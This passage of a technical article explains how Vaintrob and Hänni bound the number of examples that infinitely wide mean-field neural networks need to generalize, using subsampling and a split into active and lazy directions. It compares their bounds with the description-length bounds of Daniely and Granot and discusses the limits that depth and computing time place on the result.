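With more hidden layers, removing neurons from one layer also removes part of the input to the next. A neuron's input from the layer below is a function of x, with one value for each of the cube's 2^d points. Before learning, this function is Gaussian, and its covariance K(x, x′) is the average product of the lower layer's activations at x and x′. The eigenfunctions of K are the directions in which the function varies, and the eigenvalues are the variances in those directions. Since the activations are at most 1, the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most 1,000 directions have a variance above a cutoff of λ₀ = 0.001.

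Vaintrob and Hänni call these directions active and the others lazy. Learning can substantially change a neuron's input in the active directions, so the construction preserves them. It computes new weights that reproduce the active part of the input from the neurons it kept.

For the lazy directions, it draws fresh random weights from the prior. The lazy part matters because its total variance can be large even though each direction contributes little. For example, a million directions with a variance of one millionth each have a total variance of one. For the activation function σ(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, a neuron whose active input is 1 has an activation of 0.68 without the lazy part. Adding a lazy part of variance one lowers the average activation to 0.52.

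Replacing the learned lazy part with random values does little harm, because the training loss barely affects it. Let c be the average size of the loss's push on a neuron in the lazy directions. For any function that reads the neuron's input at p points and changes no faster than each of those values, the replacement changes the average by at most

p√λ₀ · c.

For p = c = 1 and λ₀ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. It holds at every input because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue left in the lazy part. A low reduced entropy keeps c polynomial, so a cutoff λ₀ that shrinks like a power of 1/d is small enough.

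The construction works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. The resulting width is polynomial in d, in the reduced entropy and in the inverse of the allowed error.

### From a small network to a sample bound

The total prior cost of an accurate network is Ns, so using it in place of log(1/p) in the guess-and-check bound would require a number of examples proportional to N. Vaintrob and Hänni avoid this by using the prior cost to control the structure of the learned network and then counting the parameters in its small copy.

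If a target has a polynomial reduced entropy, subsampling gives a small network f\* that computes it accurately. Because f\* doesn't depend on the training data, its training error is also small on a large enough sample. Cloning f\* shows that the negative log prior probability of wide networks with a small training error, divided by the number of neurons N, is polynomial in d. With a suitable β, the Gibbs posterior then has a small training error and a KL divergence from the prior of at most N times a polynomial.

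This is enough to subsample the learned network too. Its small copy depends on the training data, but it belongs to a class we can fix in advance, the networks with N₀ neurons per layer and bounded weights. Once n is large compared with the number of parameters in this class, up to factors for the weight sizes and the accuracy, every network in the class has a training error close to its population risk. The infinitely wide learned network is close to its copy, so it also generalizes, and the required n does not depend on its width.

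The argument requires f\* to come from the target, not the sample. A network that memorizes the n labels would also have a small training error, but its prior cost, and therefore the width N₀, would grow with n. Since a larger class needs more examples, the argument would be circular.

Memorization does help prove the converse, that learnability implies a low reduced entropy. A network with order n neurons can memorize n labels, so by cloning, the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is at most N times a polynomial in n and d. If accurate networks have posterior probability at least one half, their prior probability is at least about e^(−2·KL). The reduced entropy is therefore polynomial in d whenever n is.

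The two-layer example with 165,000 neurons has about 6.9 million parameters. If its weights are at most 5, the counting argument requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ examples to keep the training error within 0.025 of the population risk. That is several hundred times the number of possible inputs at d = 40.

Much of this comes from the proof method. For one hidden layer, the Rademacher bound of Suzuki and colleagues uses the KL divergence of the neuron distribution directly. If that divergence is 16 and no neuron's output exceeds 5, the bound guarantees the same accuracy with about 1.5 billion examples, ignoring the confidence term. Vaintrob and Hänni's argument is less efficient but also covers deeper networks.

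### Counting the bits in a description

Another line of work gets weak dependence on width without a prior over networks. Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, count the bits needed to describe a function approximately. The description may be random, but it must be right on average and have a variance of at most one at every input. If b bits are enough for every function in a class, about b/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the training error within ε of the population risk.

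A linear function w·x illustrates why this can take far fewer bits than listing the weights. If we choose one coordinate i with probability wᵢ²/|w|² and send i and wᵢ, the estimate |w|²xᵢ/wᵢ equals w·x on average and has variance at most |w|²|x|². Averaging about |w|²|x|² independent estimates reduces the variance to about one. Each estimate takes about log d bits for the coordinate, plus a few for the value of the weight, so for fixed |w|²|x|² the total grows only logarithmically with the number of weights d.

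Daniely and Granot apply the idea to networks of constant depth whose hidden layers all have d neurons, with limits on the sizes of the weight matrices. If each matrix has Frobenius norm at most M, their bound on the number of examples needed is of order dM²/ε², compared with d²M²/ε² in earlier work. The bound still holds if M measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values, which is often much smaller.

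For two-layer networks of any width, Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, reduce the dependence on N to logarithms. For activation functions whose slope is at most one, their bound is of order

|x|² |v|² (M² + S²)/ε²,

where v is the vector of output weights including the prefactor, M is the distance the hidden weights have moved and S is the largest factor by which the initial hidden weight matrix can stretch a vector.

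The two scalings give very different results here. If each neuron's input weights start with length about one, S² is about N/d in a wide network.

| | Output weights, \|v\|² | Movement, M² | Product \|v\|²(M² + S²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field scaling | 1/N | N | 1 + 1/d |
| Kernel scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 + N/d |

With inputs of length √d, the bound under mean-field scaling is of order d/ε² at every width, up to logarithms. The bound under kernel scaling grows with N. At N = 80,000 and d = 40, it is about 2,000 times larger than the mean-field bound. As with other norm bounds, the larger bound doesn't prove that kernel training needs more data. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) removes the remaining logarithms of N and d for smooth activation functions.

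These bounds depend on each neuron applying its activation function separately. Daniely and Granot construct an activation function that acts on the whole hidden layer at once and changes at a bounded rate. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to N, up to widths exponential in d, even though the limits on the weights stay the same. Small weights alone therefore don't make sample complexity independent of width.

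Vaintrob and Hänni derive the limits they need on the wide network's weights from the low KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, rather than assuming them.

### Depth, finite widths and computing time

Each layer of the subsampling argument multiplies the error by a polynomial, so the exponents in the final bounds grow in proportion to L. If the bound were d^(2L), for example, it would be polynomial in d for any fixed L, but at d = 40 it would grow from 2.6 million for L = 2 to about 10³² for L = 10.

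A network of polynomial size is roughly a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, so the theorem resembles the statement that mean-field networks learn any function a small circuit can compute. Vaintrob and Hänni offer this only as motivation, because depth distinguishes important classes of circuits and they don't track it precisely enough in their constructions.

The theorem is also weaker at finite widths than at infinite width. At polynomial widths, the bound depends on the parameter count of the network itself, so with two or more hidden layers, doubling a large width roughly quadruples the number of examples guaranteed to suffice. At infinite width, the parameter count depends only on the small copy. The theorem doesn't cover finite widths larger than any polynomial, where averages over neurons still fluctuate and the proof would have to control the fluctuations at all 2^d inputs at once.

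Vaintrob and Hänni leave those widths to a companion paper, along with scalings that suppress the random part of the network more strongly than mean-field scaling. With such scalings, the lazy part is too small to affect the output at the chosen accuracy, so subsampling can drop it. They describe mean-field scaling as the delicate case because the lazy part, the weight prior and the training error all matter equally.

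The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to sample from the Gibbs posterior. For two-layer networks, noisy gradient descent would eventually sample from it, but when β grows with d the noise is low, and the known bounds on running time are exponential. An unknown parity of half the inputs is therefore learnable from polynomially many examples at infinite width, although no known gradient method finds it in a reasonable time.
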